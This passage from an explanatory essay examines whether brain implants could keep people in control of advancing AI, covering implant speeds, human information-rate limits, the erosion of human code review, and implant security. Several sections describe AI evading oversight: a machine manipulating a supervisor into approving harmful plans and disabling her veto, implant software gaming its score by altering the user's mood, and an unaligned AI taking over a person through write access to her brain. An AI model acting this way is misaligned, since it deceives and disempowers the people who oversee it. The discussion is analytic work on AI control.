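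University groups have published more about their participants' results. According to Brown University's *Brain-computer interface allows man with ALS to ‘speak’ again* (2024), Harrell used his speech decoder for over 248 hours of conversation in 32 weeks, and it got up to 97% of his words right. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* adds that his caregivers learned to set it up at home, and he then used it almost daily. El Español puts the device's speed at about 32 words a minute, though it credits the work to Stanford rather than the University of California, Davis.

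Blackrock Neurotech's *Speech BCI Achieves 62 WPM* quotes the abstract of a study in which one participant silently attempted to speak while electrodes recorded from the surface of her speech cortex. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes two people who typed on an imaginary keyboard by attempting to move their fingers. The table gives the speed of the faster of the two. For comparison, it also gives the speeds of a fast typist and a person giving a talk, both from Zheng and Meister's *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024). All conversions use six characters a word.

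| Method | Words a minute | Words wrong | Bits a second, before errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted finger movements (Scientific American) | 22 | 1.6% | 2.2 |
| Harrell's speech decoder | about 32 | 3% at best | 3.2 |
| Stanford speech decoder, 2023 | 62 | 23.8% | 6.2 |
| Neuralink speech decoder, 2026 | 75 | 5.8% | 7.5 |
| Surface electrodes, 2023 (Blackrock Neurotech) | 78 | 25% | 7.8 |
| Fast typist, no implant | 120 | – | 12 |
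| Person giving a talk, no implant | 160 | – | 16 |

Neuralink's participant was slightly slower than the woman with surface electrodes had been three years earlier, although El Español says that Neuralink offers more speed than comparable projects. The improvement is in accuracy. Her decoder got one word in four wrong with a vocabulary of about a thousand words, while Neuralink's got one in seventeen wrong with a vocabulary more than a hundred times larger. One wrong word in seventeen is only a nuisance in conversation, but it could be serious in an instruction to a machine, for example if the decoder misses the word "not".

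Some of this accuracy comes from using a dictionary. A team at UC Davis built a decoder that turns brain signals into a synthetic voice almost instantly, without first choosing words, so the speaker can control intonation. *A neural brain implant provides near instantaneous speech* reports that listeners always matched a recording of the voice to the right sentence when they had six to choose from. When they had to write down what they heard without any options, they got 43.75% of the words wrong.

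### Ten bits a second

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, don't expect implants to convey much more than typing or talking does. They estimate that nearly every kind of human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second. At five characters to a word, someone typing 120 words a minute makes 10 keystrokes a second, and they count each keystroke as one bit. Meister told The Transmitter that this amounts to choosing among about 1,000 strings of letters the typist could produce in the next second.

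Only differences that matter to the task count towards the total. In typing, for example, hitting a different key changes the text, but hitting the same key harder or yawning doesn't.

Typing speed might be limited by the fingers, so Zheng and Meister also looked at how fast people take in information. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold, and solves the cube from memory. There are about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. A record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, taking in 11.8 bits a second. Solving it took a little over seven seconds, not far longer than studying it, which suggests that hands are not much slower than minds. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits a second. The record for memorising binary digits is about 5 bits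 a second.

Some of their other figures are well above 10 bits a second. They give 28 to 45 for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. A study of 17 languages found a rate of 39 for speech, though they point out that this figure still includes much of the redundancy in language. They aren't much concerned by a factor of four, because the light-sensitive cells of one eye can send more than a billion bits a second.

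Zheng and Meister call the opposite belief "the Musk illusion". People feel that their minds contain far more than they can express, because they could do or think any of about a thousand things in the next second, but they can do only one. Zheng and Meister suggest that Musk could just use a telephone, because they predict that his brain will communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second.

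If Zheng and Meister are right, people are limited by how fast they think rather than how fast they move their fingers, so a faster link does very little for anyone who can already type or talk. Harrell gained a great deal from his implant because he had lost his voice. By Zheng and Meister's count of five characters a word, Neuralink's participant is already at about 6 bits a second and could not quite double that. An implant would not let a healthy engineer check ten times as many of an AI system's plans, because she spends most of her time working out whether each plan is any good.

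### Is the limit real?

Other neuroscientists accept at least part of this. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told Scientific American that neural engineering may never get around the limit on conscious thought. Even Britton Sauerbrei, who has criticised the estimate in print, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025).

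Sauerbrei and his colleague Pruszynski argue that the estimated limit doesn't apply to the unconscious control of movement, which they say engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information. Xie and Alanwar (2026) summarise their comment in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*

Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics and so has implants to sell, gives an idea of the quantities involved. Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, takes 14 groups of joints, allows each of them ten positions, and updates them ten times a second. Describing a person's posture then takes

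14 × log₂ 10 × 10 ≈ 465 bits a second

This matters for moving a robot body and feeling at home in it, but it helps much less with supervising an AI system. Deciding whether to allow a plan is slow, conscious work, and Sauerbrei accepts that the limit applies to that kind of work.

Angle argues more convincingly that a device may have to record a brain in great detail to find the few bits the person is trying to convey. A police camera similarly needs a sharp picture to read a number plate, even though the number takes only a few bytes to send. So adding electrodes can make sense even if nobody ever exceeds 10 bits a second.

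People also probably don't have one fixed rate. In *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, Lam and Zénon (2021) studied people following a moving target and found that their information rate rose with the difficulty of the task. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) estimated the capacity for selecting and prioritising information at only 3 to 4 bits a second. The rate depends on the task and how it is measured, but neither study suggests the speeds Musk has in mind.

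The harder problem for Zheng and Meister is that their measurements come from people using their own bodies. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, doubts the high-bandwidth vision but allows that the brain might contain a faster stream of plans or meanings. The evidence from speedcubers doesn't rule this out, since we know what they took in only from what their hands later did.

An implant could settle the question. If a participant produces 1,000 coherent words a minute and agrees afterwards that they were what she meant to say, Zheng and Meister will have been wrong. In October 2026 Musk wrote that Neuralink's output would "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years", but the company's target for its speech trial is 140 words a minute, slower than a person giving a talk.

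A person's agreement matters because a device can read things she never chose to express. Jiang distinguishes what the electrodes record, what a program can infer from the recording, and what the person has selected and confirmed. A word may be active in someone's brain because she is about to say it, or because she has just decided not to. A 68-year-old woman in Michigan received the first implant in Paradromics' clinical trial in June 2026. Entrepreneur's *She Couldn’t Speak Until a Revolutionary Brain Implant Turned Her Thoughts Into* quotes Angle saying the device can detect words whether she tries to say them, imagines them, or "even if she just listens". Somebody has to pick out the words she means to say, and if she does it herself, the selection can go only as fast as she does.

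Good predictions can let a person do more through a slow channel. Zheng and Meister suggest that a paralysed person could say "sip beer" and leave the rest to a robot that knows her habits. If an AI system offered its supervisor 1,024 well-prepared plans, ten bits would be enough to choose one, and a single bit would be enough to stop it. So a low information rate does not prevent people from making important decisions. But somebody has to draw up the plans, and the supervisor would need far more than a second to compare them.

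### Getting information into the brain

A supervisor also has to find out what the machine is doing, and implants are much worse at putting information into the brain than at getting it out. A speech decoder needs only enough of the signal to tell the words apart. To write a word or a picture into the brain, engineers would have to create the right pattern of activity. But an electrode's current excites whichever neurons are near it, including ones that normally have different functions. To find out whether it worked, engineers usually have to ask the person what she experienced.

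Writing signals to the brain works best when they don't have to carry a particular message. For example, the electrodes that treat Parkinson's disease change how a brain circuit behaves, and they can do this without conveying any information to the patient.

Retinal implants, which were meant to send more specific information into the nervous system, have had discouraging results. In some forms of blindness, the light-sensitive cells die but the nerve cells behind them survive, so companies built implants that stimulated the surviving cells with signals from a camera. Zheng and Meister report that after decades of work all the patients remained legally blind. The main companies have since gone out of business, leaving patients with abandoned hardware in their eyes.

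Neuralink plans to stimulate the visual cortex instead, with an implant called Blindsight. According to Neurotech Reports, the company's new stimulation chip has 1,680 channels and had not yet been implanted in a person when the newsletter appeared. The primary visual cortex has about a billion neurons by Zheng and Meister's count, so each channel would have to serve roughly 600,000 of them.

Zheng and Meister would rather have a computer describe the scene aloud, which takes only a few bits a second and no surgery. Angle agrees that this is probably more useful than an implant that produces a hundred tiny flashes of light, but replies that someone who wants to see her children's faces again will not be satisfied with a description. He is right, but his argument is for restoring sight, and a supervisor of AI systems can usually see already. She can read at 28 to 45 bits a second, so she would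 have no reason to want an implant unless it did better than that.

Skills are even harder to write into a brain, despite Koch's hopes. In Jiang's example, engineers copy a pattern of brain activity from one pianist to another. The pattern would have to suit the second pianist's hands, muscles, senses and way of correcting mistakes, all of which developed through her practice. Jiang thinks stimulation might speed up learning, and leaves open whether purely factual knowledge could be written in directly.

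### What Merge Labs is planning

Merge Labs, the startup Altman co-founded, hopes to do without electrodes. The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup* reports that the company raised $252 million in a seed round that OpenAI joined in January 2026. It plans to use molecules to make contact with neurons, along with ultrasound, which it expects to reach more neurons with less invasive surgery.

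Ultrasound can reach deep into the brain, but by itself it mostly shows changes in blood flow, which lag behind the neurons by a second or more. That is too slow for decoding speech, since Neuralink's participant produces more than one word a second. The molecules might remove the delay if they responded to a neuron firing in a way that ultrasound could detect. Someone would then have to find a safe way to get them into a living human brain and keep them working there.

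So far these are plans. The Decoder describes Merge Labs' aims, funding and choice of technique, but no results in animals or people. The company promises safer interfaces with higher bandwidth, and the safety would be worth having even if Zheng and Meister are right that the bandwidth would go unused.

### Will implants arrive in time?

In January 2026 Neuralink had 21 people in its trials worldwide. NDTV Profit's *Heartfelt Breakthrough* reported in September that Neuralink's speech implant was still experimental and not available as a general treatment. Paradromics plans to enrol ten people.

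AI systems are improving much faster than brain-computer interfaces. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person, was doubling about every four months. If the trend continued, that length would grow eightfold in a year and 512-fold in three. In the three years between Stanford's speech decoder and Neuralink's, the number of words a minute rose by about a fifth, and the share of wrong words fell by three quarters.

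Task length and words a minute measure different things, so the ratio between them means little. No one knows how long the trend in AI will last, either. But the case for merging as a way to keep up depends on implants improving about as fast as AI, and the published results don't show that.

The number of people with implants matters too. If Neuralink's 21 participants doubled every year, they would pass a million in about fifteen and a half years. An advocate could reply that a few hundred well-placed supervisors would be enough, and the same growth rate would produce 500 implanted people in under five years. But those people would have to be the supervisors, and regulators would need to allow brain surgery on healthy people for a benefit that no trial has yet shown.

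AE Studio, an American software company, had worked on brain-computer interfaces but moved towards alignment research as it came to expect powerful AI sooner. That was the expectation of one company with experience of the interfaces, and it may have been wrong.

AI systems could also speed up work on implants, perhaps by helping to design electrodes or find useful molecules. But they can't do much to shorten a study of whether an electrode still works after five years. If AI laboratories agreed to the limits that Altman and Brockman have proposed, there would be more time for such studies, and fifteen years might be soon enough.

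## Would the human part still decide once the machine part is stronger?

Suppose good implants arrive in time, and a person and an AI use one to work as a single system. At first each can do things the other can't, but the AI keeps improving while her brain stays much the same. Critics of merging have argued since the early 2000s that she would end up deciding very little, though they disagree about how soon this would happen and what would become of her.

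### From insignificant to absent

The AI researcher Hugo de Garis thought merging people with computers was pointless because computers could have so much more processing power than brains. In Sotala and Yampolskiy's summary of his view, the biological part of the hybrid would be insignificant, and the resulting mind would hardly differ from a pure AGI. They report that the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made the same argument, although he favours connecting brains to computers, and that he expected the connection to let people keep pace with AGIs for only a couple of extra decades.

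A small part can still control a large one. A car key does none of the work of moving a car, but the car won't start without it. So comparing the processing power of the two parts doesn't settle which would decide. Sotala and Yampolskiy think the answer depends on how engineers augment the brain. An artificial extension that worked on the same principles as the brain, and joined with it gradually, might leave a person roughly human, with her original values. A program very unlike a brain could change how her brain worked. Nobody knows how to build the first kind, and today's commercial AI systems are much closer to the second.

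Richard Price objects that the control problem would reappear inside the merged person, between her cortex and the external brain attached to it. Someone who couldn't control a superior machine when it was separate from her would need a reason to think that connecting it to her brain would help.

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, expects the person to disappear from the partnership altogether. He compares several kinds of control using a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!" The better the car can infer her needs, the less her words determine where it goes. Under explicit control, it stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it waits until it can pull over safely. Under aligned control, it infers that she needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes her to the gym without waiting for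 her to speak, because it predicts that she would benefit from exercise.

Yampolskiy treats the cyborg as a fifth kind of control. It might have advantages early on, but if AI improves and the brain doesn't, the human part becomes "nothing but a bottleneck", and he expects the system to drop it, explicitly or implicitly. Explicit removal would be easy to see, since somebody would have to disconnect the person. If the removal were implicit, the person would stay connected and go on approving whatever reached them, still holding authority but no longer in control. Yampolskiy admits in a footnote that genetic enhancement or uploading might let the human part keep up, but says this would replace humanity with essentially a different species.

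An article on The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, responded to Musk's 2017 remarks about merging by describing how the person might stop being useful. At first, people could fill gaps in the algorithms' abilities, such as making decisions that depend on subtle features of the situation. As the algorithms improve, there is less reason to include anyone. Machines have already closed many of the gaps that existed in 2017.

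Niplav adds that while the AI is weaker than the person, the AI limits what the pair can do. Once the AI is better than people at most of what a task requires, the person becomes the limit, partly because she thinks more slowly and partly because somebody has to translate the AI's concepts into hers. Niplav worries that AI systems with no human part would then outcompete the pair, but doesn't claim that the pair would be no better than the person alone.

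### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law to find how much faster a whole program runs when they speed up only part of it. It applies equally well to a person and a machine. Let f be the share of the work that must pass through the person, measured by the time it originally took, and let s be how many times faster the machine does the rest. The whole job then runs faster by a factor of

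1 ÷ [f + (1 − f)/s]

If a person spends 10 hours of a 100-hour project making decisions, f is 0.1. If the machine does everything else ten times faster, the other 90 hours shrink to 9 and the project takes 19 hours. If the machine does it a hundred times faster, the project takes 10.9 hours. No machine can bring the total below the 10 hours the person needs, so the project can never run more than ten times faster.

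An implant that doubled the speed of her decisions would cut her 10 hours to 5 and raise the limit on the project's speedup to 20 times. A rival that left people out would have no such limit. The table shows how many times faster the whole project runs in each case.

| Speed of the machine | With the person | With the person at double speed | Without a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | 5.3 | 7.1 | 10 |
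| 100 times faster | 9.2 | 16.9 | 100 |
| 1,000 times faster | 9.9 | 19.6 | 1,000 |

With the fastest machine, the rival finishes the project in six minutes. The merged system takes a little over five hours, even with the implant.

The merged system could catch up if the person did less. If only 1% of the work had to pass through her, the limit would rise from 10 to 100, but she would make a tenth as many decisions. Ten people could also divide the decisions, which works if the decisions are unrelated. If they are related, the ten have to spend time talking, which adds to the human share of the work, and none of them has seen the whole project.

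The volume of material can defeat a supervisor even before anyone asks her to decide anything. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated a case in which about 1,200 AI agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. That count comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). If each item contained 100 words, which is only an assumption, and one person read 250 words a minute, she would need

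70,000 × 100 ÷ 250 = 28,000 minutes ≈ 467 hours

or about 58 working days of eight hours. An implant that doubled her reading speed, which no implant can do, would bring this down to 29 days. Ten readers could finish in six days, though each would have read only one message in ten. She could also ask an AI system for a summary, but then she would be relying on another machine to tell her what mattered.

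Niplav's objection that machines soon overtake any fixed gain in a person's speed is stronger the faster machines improve. According to Anthropic, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete doubles every four months. If machines' speed doubled at that rate, a tenfold gain in a person's speed would last about 13 months. To last Kurzweil's couple of decades, the gain would have to be a factor of 2⁶⁰, or about a billion billion. Task length isn't the same as speed, and the trend may not continue, so these figures only show how much depends on the machines' rate of improvement.

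A commenter on *We have to Upgrade*, a LessWrong post that recommends implants to stay in control, is much less hopeful than Kurzweil. The commenter expects enhancement to keep people level with AGI for a few weeks or months at most, because AI systems would be speeding up AI research while human brains stayed about the same. On this view, the human part of a cyborg would soon make so little difference that the cyborg would basically be an AI system.

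### Centaurs and other teams

The favourite example of a successful mixed team comes from chess. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year he played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both players could consult a computer during the games. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but with them the match ended 3–3. He thought the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. In 2005, two American amateurs with three computers won an online tournament against a field that included grandmasters with their own computers. Players called these mixed teams centaurs, after the half-human, half-horse creatures of Greek myth.

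The amateurs' victory shows that knowing how to work with a computer can be worth more than being good at chess. It doesn't show that a person will always have something to add, because chess programs kept improving. *Cyborg periods*, another LessWrong post, describes three stages a field can pass through. In the human period, people outperform machines. In the cyborg period, teams of people and machines outperform either alone. In the AI period, machines do about as well without people as with them, and the human contribution is "negligible to negative". According to the post, chess and go have been through all three stages, but global supply chains have been in a cyborg period for decades, and some fields may never leave it.

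Chess is only one game, and a rather unusual one. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked at a much wider range of tasks. They collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people did alone, how well an AI system did alone, and how well the two did together. Some experiments had several conditions, so the analysis covers 370 comparisons. To compare results as different as diagnoses and essays, they used Hedges' g, which is roughly

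g = (average score of the teams − average score of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

where the standard deviation measures how widely the scores vary.

On average, the human–AI teams did better than people working alone (g = 0.64). But they did worse than whichever of the two, the person or the AI, was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

Where people were better than the AI, the team did better than either alone (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments tested both situations with the same design. In sorting pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

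People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people's ability to tell when to overrule the machine depends on how good they are at the task themselves. That would explain both results, though they offer it only as a hypothesis. If it's right, people supervising a machine that is better than they are at the task would struggle to tell when it is wrong.

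These experiments used older AI systems, most of which didn't generate text or pictures. The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, drew on 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. Teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, since most experimenters never tested the AI alone. The confidence intervals of the old and new figures overlap, so the results don't show that teams have become worse.

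*AutoAnalysis* is itself the work of humans and AI agents. The agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. They call this a sanity check rather than a formal test of reliability. Doing the whole review by hand would have taken them far longer, and they would have had to start again every time new studies appeared.

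The newer analysis also found that teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task than when both worked on the same thing. The earlier analysis had found only three experiments that divided the work in advance. Dividing the work may not have caused the better results, because experiments that do so may differ in other ways too. Still, it makes sense that a person would add more by doing what she is better at than by second-guessing a machine about which hotel reviews are fake. This is a problem for merging, because machines may become better than her at more of these tasks.

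An advocate of merging could object that all these experiments measured performance, when the aim is to keep control. Suppose the program that spots fake reviews secretly favoured one chain of hotels. A company might reasonably accept 69% accuracy instead of 73% to have a person watching it. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that a team can be worth having when the AI doesn't share people's values, even if the AI would score higher alone. But the person would still have to notice the favouritism, and she is right about fake reviews only 55% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%.

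### What happened to the code reviewers

Programming gives a better idea of what happens in a real workplace when the machine's share of the work grows quickly. Programmers submit changes to software as "pull requests", which a colleague normally reviews before they become part of the program. AI systems now write much of the code, and the reviewer's job is close to the one advocates of merging imagine for people in general.

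*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed, and they roughly met that target after ten months. By the end of the study, AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests, and the total was 3.1 times its level in early 2025. The number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

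The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. Nearly all of the decline in human review came from reviews with a written comment, which fell from about 39% of pull requests to about 21%. Reviews in which a human clicked "approve" without writing anything stayed at about half of all pull requests. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment as before.

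This looks a lot like the implicit removal that Yampolskiy predicted. The reviewers kept their jobs and their right to reject a change, but they looked at a smaller share of the code and had less to say about it. Near the end of the period, the company also began letting some changes through with only an AI review.

It's less clear that anything went wrong. The company didn't have to undo a larger share of its changes than before, and He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Perhaps the automated reviewers work well. But the study's measures can miss faults that take a long time to appear, and it covered one company that was unusually keen on AI. Human reviewers also learn how the software works by reading its code, and the number of reversed changes doesn't measure how many people at the company still understand it.

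Other studies find less human review where AI does more of the work, though the reasons are less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. About 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI were reviewed by someone other than their author, and this hardly changed over the period. The rate for pull requests with signs of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower, but that gap disappears after adjusting for how much each person contributed. Among people who run fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%. Colleagues had reviewed only about half of these people's work even in early 2024, before they had agents to run, so the agents can explain only part of the difference. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source software, most pull requests by a person working with AI closed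 without any explicit review. Newcomers who used AI got their changes through faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large multinational software company and interviewed 24. Those who used AI to review code reported no less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. This may be because the people with the most to review were also the most likely to seek help from AI. The strategies respondents found most useful included giving reviewers more time and support, having code authors do more of the checking first, and saving human attention for what matters most. Reviewers were also focusing less on details and more on the design and purpose of a change.

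Deciding whether a feature should exist is more important than correcting its punctuation, so this could be seen as a promotion for the reviewer, as long as she understands the code well enough to know whether it does what its description claims.

### Checking and refusing

A person doesn't always need to be as capable as a machine to check its work. Most people need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051, but only one multiplication to check that 83 and 97 do. Mathematicians can likewise have a simple program check a long proof that none of them could have found, provided someone has written the proof in a formal language. When checking is this easy, very little of the work has to pass through a person, so the bottleneck hardly matters.

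Plans for a company or an army can seldom be checked with a short calculation. To judge a plan to reorganise a hospital, a reviewer may have to understand nearly as much as the planner did. Code is easier to check because programmers can run tests, but they have to know what to test for. In the study by He and colleagues, reviewers had much less to do than someone writing the same code from scratch, and they still couldn't keep up.

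People may also notice mistakes that a machine misses. The Conversation describes a hypothetical airport security officer with an implant that scans thousands of faces. At the time, changing less than 1% of a picture could make a recognition system mistake a person for a bicycle. A criminal might exploit this, but the trick might not fool the officer. The team that sorted birds better than either partner probably benefited in a similar way, since a person can correct a machine only where they make different mistakes. An officer who saw only the machine's conclusions would lose this advantage.

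Refusing a plan takes less ability than making one. A patient who knows no surgery can refuse an operation, and a company's board can dismiss a chief executive who understands the business better than they do. But the board needs some sign that things are going badly and enough time to act. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, which Sotala and Yampolskiy mention, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Automated trading contributed to the fall, and supervisors had little time to work out what was happening.

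Doing nothing also has to be safe. The patient who refuses can usually go home, but a passenger who stops the autopilot during a landing has to know how to fly the plane.

If harmful plans are rare, a person who refuses a plan will usually be wrong. Suppose one plan in a thousand is harmful, and she stops 90% of the harmful plans and mistakenly stops 5% of the good ones. In a thousand plans, she would stop an average of 0.9 harmful ones and about 50 good ones, which is about 55 mistakes for every success. Her veto is still worth having if a harmful plan does more than 55 times as much damage as stopping a good one, as a disaster easily would. But her employer would see the mistakes every week and might never see the disaster she prevented, so a rival without a veto would look better run until something went badly wrong.

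This assumes that the harmful plans are mistakes. If the machine is deliberately trying to get her to approve a harmful plan, she may stop far fewer than 90% of them, and the machine also has a reason to disable her veto.

### The amygdala's position

Musk's comparison with the limbic system suggests another reply, that a person could give an AI its purposes much as the older parts of the brain give the cortex many of its purposes. *We have to Upgrade* expresses the hope that people might become "something like the amygdala of the neo-neo-cortex". The amygdala is a small part of the limbic system with a large role in fear and other emotions.

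This is the best answer to de Garis, because it gives a real example of a less intelligent part directing a more intelligent one. Niplav's objection that an unaligned AI would have goals of its own still applies. A human in the amygdala's position would also have to compete from the start with machines that worked without a human part. The older parts of the brain have never faced such competition, because no animal has ever had only a cortex.

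Even in the brain, the arrangement doesn't always give the older parts what they evolved to get. A taste for sweetness led our ancestors to ripe fruit, which contains energy. Their descendants invented artificial sweeteners, which satisfy the taste but supply almost no energy. If an AI served a person's reactions this skilfully, she might feel that everything was going well without getting what the reactions were for.

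### Rivals with no human part

Competition may prevent the people who run a merged system from keeping its human part. *Cognition spaces* (2026) distinguishes hybrids in which a person can still monitor, understand and restrain the whole system from hybrids in which her control has weakened even though she is tightly connected to the machine. It also suggests that selection would favour whatever traits make the combined system perform better. Those traits might not include her ability to stop the machine.

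Economists sometimes answer that a weaker partner can still find work because the stronger one gains by specialising. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply with the economic historian Gregory Clark's example of horses. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, after the internal combustion engine had taken over much of their work. Every horse could have kept its job at a low enough wage, but that wage wouldn't have covered its feed. A person with an implant would also be expensive to keep, and her employer would bear the cost of waiting for her as well as her salary.

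The law could require a human part. If every company had to put a tenth of its work through a person, none could work more than ten times faster than people alone, and no company would lose business to a rival by obeying. The rule would have to apply in every country, though. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that one country's refusal to cooperate in regulating AGI might be enough to cause a catastrophe, and that a country might refuse because the others were holding back. They still support regulation, partly because governments have agreed on international rules for many other technologies.

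They also point out that rules work badly when people consider them a nuisance and obey only the letter. A law that required human approval could easily produce more silent approvals like those He and colleagues counted. To protect control as well as authority, the law would have to cover how much time reviewers have, what they can see, and whether they ever say no.

A limit on the machines might be easier to accept than a rule about people alone. In the table above, when the machine works a thousand times faster than before, the rival without a person is about a hundred times faster than the merged system. When the machine works only ten times faster, the rival is less than twice as fast. A company might accept that difference for safety, or a government might offset it with a subsidy. Altman and Brockman's proposal to limit how far AI can get ahead of people would therefore help the human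 part keep its role, if laboratories agreed to it and kept to it.

### How much a short partnership could achieve

People and machines might be strongest together for only a few years. *Cyborg periods* argues that even brief periods like this may be pivotal, and that much depends on the order in which different fields reach them. In one future it sketches, AI automates coordination between people before it automates AI research. In another, AI research comes first. If the tools for negotiating and checking agreements arrived early, governments could use them to agree on limits while human decisions still counted. If AI research came first, governments might have to negotiate with the old tools while the machines improved faster than ever.

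"Cyborgism", a 2023 LessWrong post, applies the idea only to alignment research. It proposes that researchers use language models to extend their own thinking while still deciding where the research goes. This requires no surgery and need not be permanent. If the researchers found a way to make later systems share human aims, it would matter less that those systems could work without human help.

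The commenter who expected enhancement to keep people competitive for only weeks or months similarly argues that its main value could be in helping them make better early decisions, such as how to align the first AGIs. But enhancement would have to reach many people before AGI arrived, and the commenter doubts that it will. *We have to Upgrade* guesses, with very wide margins of error, that people were about 15 years from being able to upgrade themselves and about six years from losing control. On those figures, people would need another way to control the machines for the nine years in between.

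## Who else could control a person with an implant?

Even if the person in a merged system kept the power to decide, somebody else might influence her decisions. An implant runs software that she didn't write and can't inspect, and she usually needs a surgeon to remove it. Murphy's classified directive in *RoboCop* is a fictional example. In reality, the AI system, the manufacturer, an employer, a government or a criminal might gain some power over her, and a safeguard against one of them may not protect her from the others.

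### The AI system

A device that both records and stimulates brain activity can run as a closed loop, like Clynes and Kline's blood-pressure regulator, and adjust each stimulation to the activity it has just measured. Doctors already use such devices for epilepsy and Parkinson's disease. In 2013 the FDA approved an implant that detects the electrical signs of a seizure and responds with a pulse of current, and some newer Parkinson's stimulators also adjust to the patient's brain signals.

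Stimulation can change mood as well as movement. In 1999 doctors in Paris described a woman with Parkinson's disease who became desperately sad within seconds when they switched on one of her electrodes, and recovered within 90 seconds after they switched it off. In 2021 doctors in San Francisco reported on a woman with severe depression. They programmed an implant to stimulate one part of her brain whenever it detected a pattern of activity in another part that went with her worst symptoms. She improved quickly, though she was only one patient. Milder stimulation no longer requires surgery. According to *The Brain-Computer Interface Race Is On* (Hethcoat, 2026), the FDA approved a prescription stimulator in December 2025 that people with major depression can use at home.

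In all these cases people chose the treatment and decided what counted as success. No known implant has learned to steer its user's mood or choices for a purpose that nobody intended. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) explain how one might. AI systems sometimes find unexpected ways to achieve a good score, which researchers call specification gaming. Suppose an implant's designers score it by how quickly its user gets through her work. Its software varies the stimulation slightly and keeps the changes that raise the score. If a small lift in mood makes her approve an agent's suggestions with less hesitation, the software will learn to produce that lift, even though its designers never intended it to affect her mood.

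A program can detect an effect that is much too weak for a person to notice. Say that she normally approves half of the agent's suggestions, and that a certain stimulation raises this to 52%. If she considers 300 suggestions a day, she approves about six more than usual. To tell this from chance, the program needs enough decisions for a difference of 0.02 to equal about two standard errors. With n decisions under each condition,

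2 × √(0.5/n) = 0.02, so n = 5,000

That makes 10,000 decisions, which would take one user about 33 days. A company that pooled the records of 100 users would have the answer in eight hours. An honest auditor with the same records could find the effect just as fast, which is a good reason to make companies keep the records.

The woman in Paris could tell her doctors that something was wrong, but a slight change in mood is easier to explain away. People are good at explaining choices they never made. In a Swedish experiment published in 2005, participants picked the more attractive of two photographed faces and then gave their reasons, but the experimenters had secretly switched some of the photographs. The participants missed most of the switches and explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues expect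 it to hide an implant's influence too. They also claim that research has demonstrated that subtle changes to a brain-computer interface's feedback can bias decisions without the user noticing. But in that passage they cite only a law review article and a policy paper, so for implants the idea is still a reasonable conjecture.

A device that can only read from the brain is much safer than one that can also write to it. Niplav argues that write access would make it easier for an unaligned AI to take control of a person and use her to set up more copies of itself. Restricting the AI to writing a few bits to a small region might not help much, because brain regions aren't isolated from one another. People have long practice at resisting manipulative speech but none at resisting signals sent directly to their neurons. Read-only access rules out this kind of takeover, though the AI could still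 learn about human psychology faster.

A read-only implant and a screen can still form a closed loop, since the program can use her reaction to one sentence to choose the next. But she has to read the sentences for them to influence her, so she can look away, and a friend can read the same screen and tell her that it is flattering her. If an implant instead stimulated her brain with electric current, nobody beside her could see the current.

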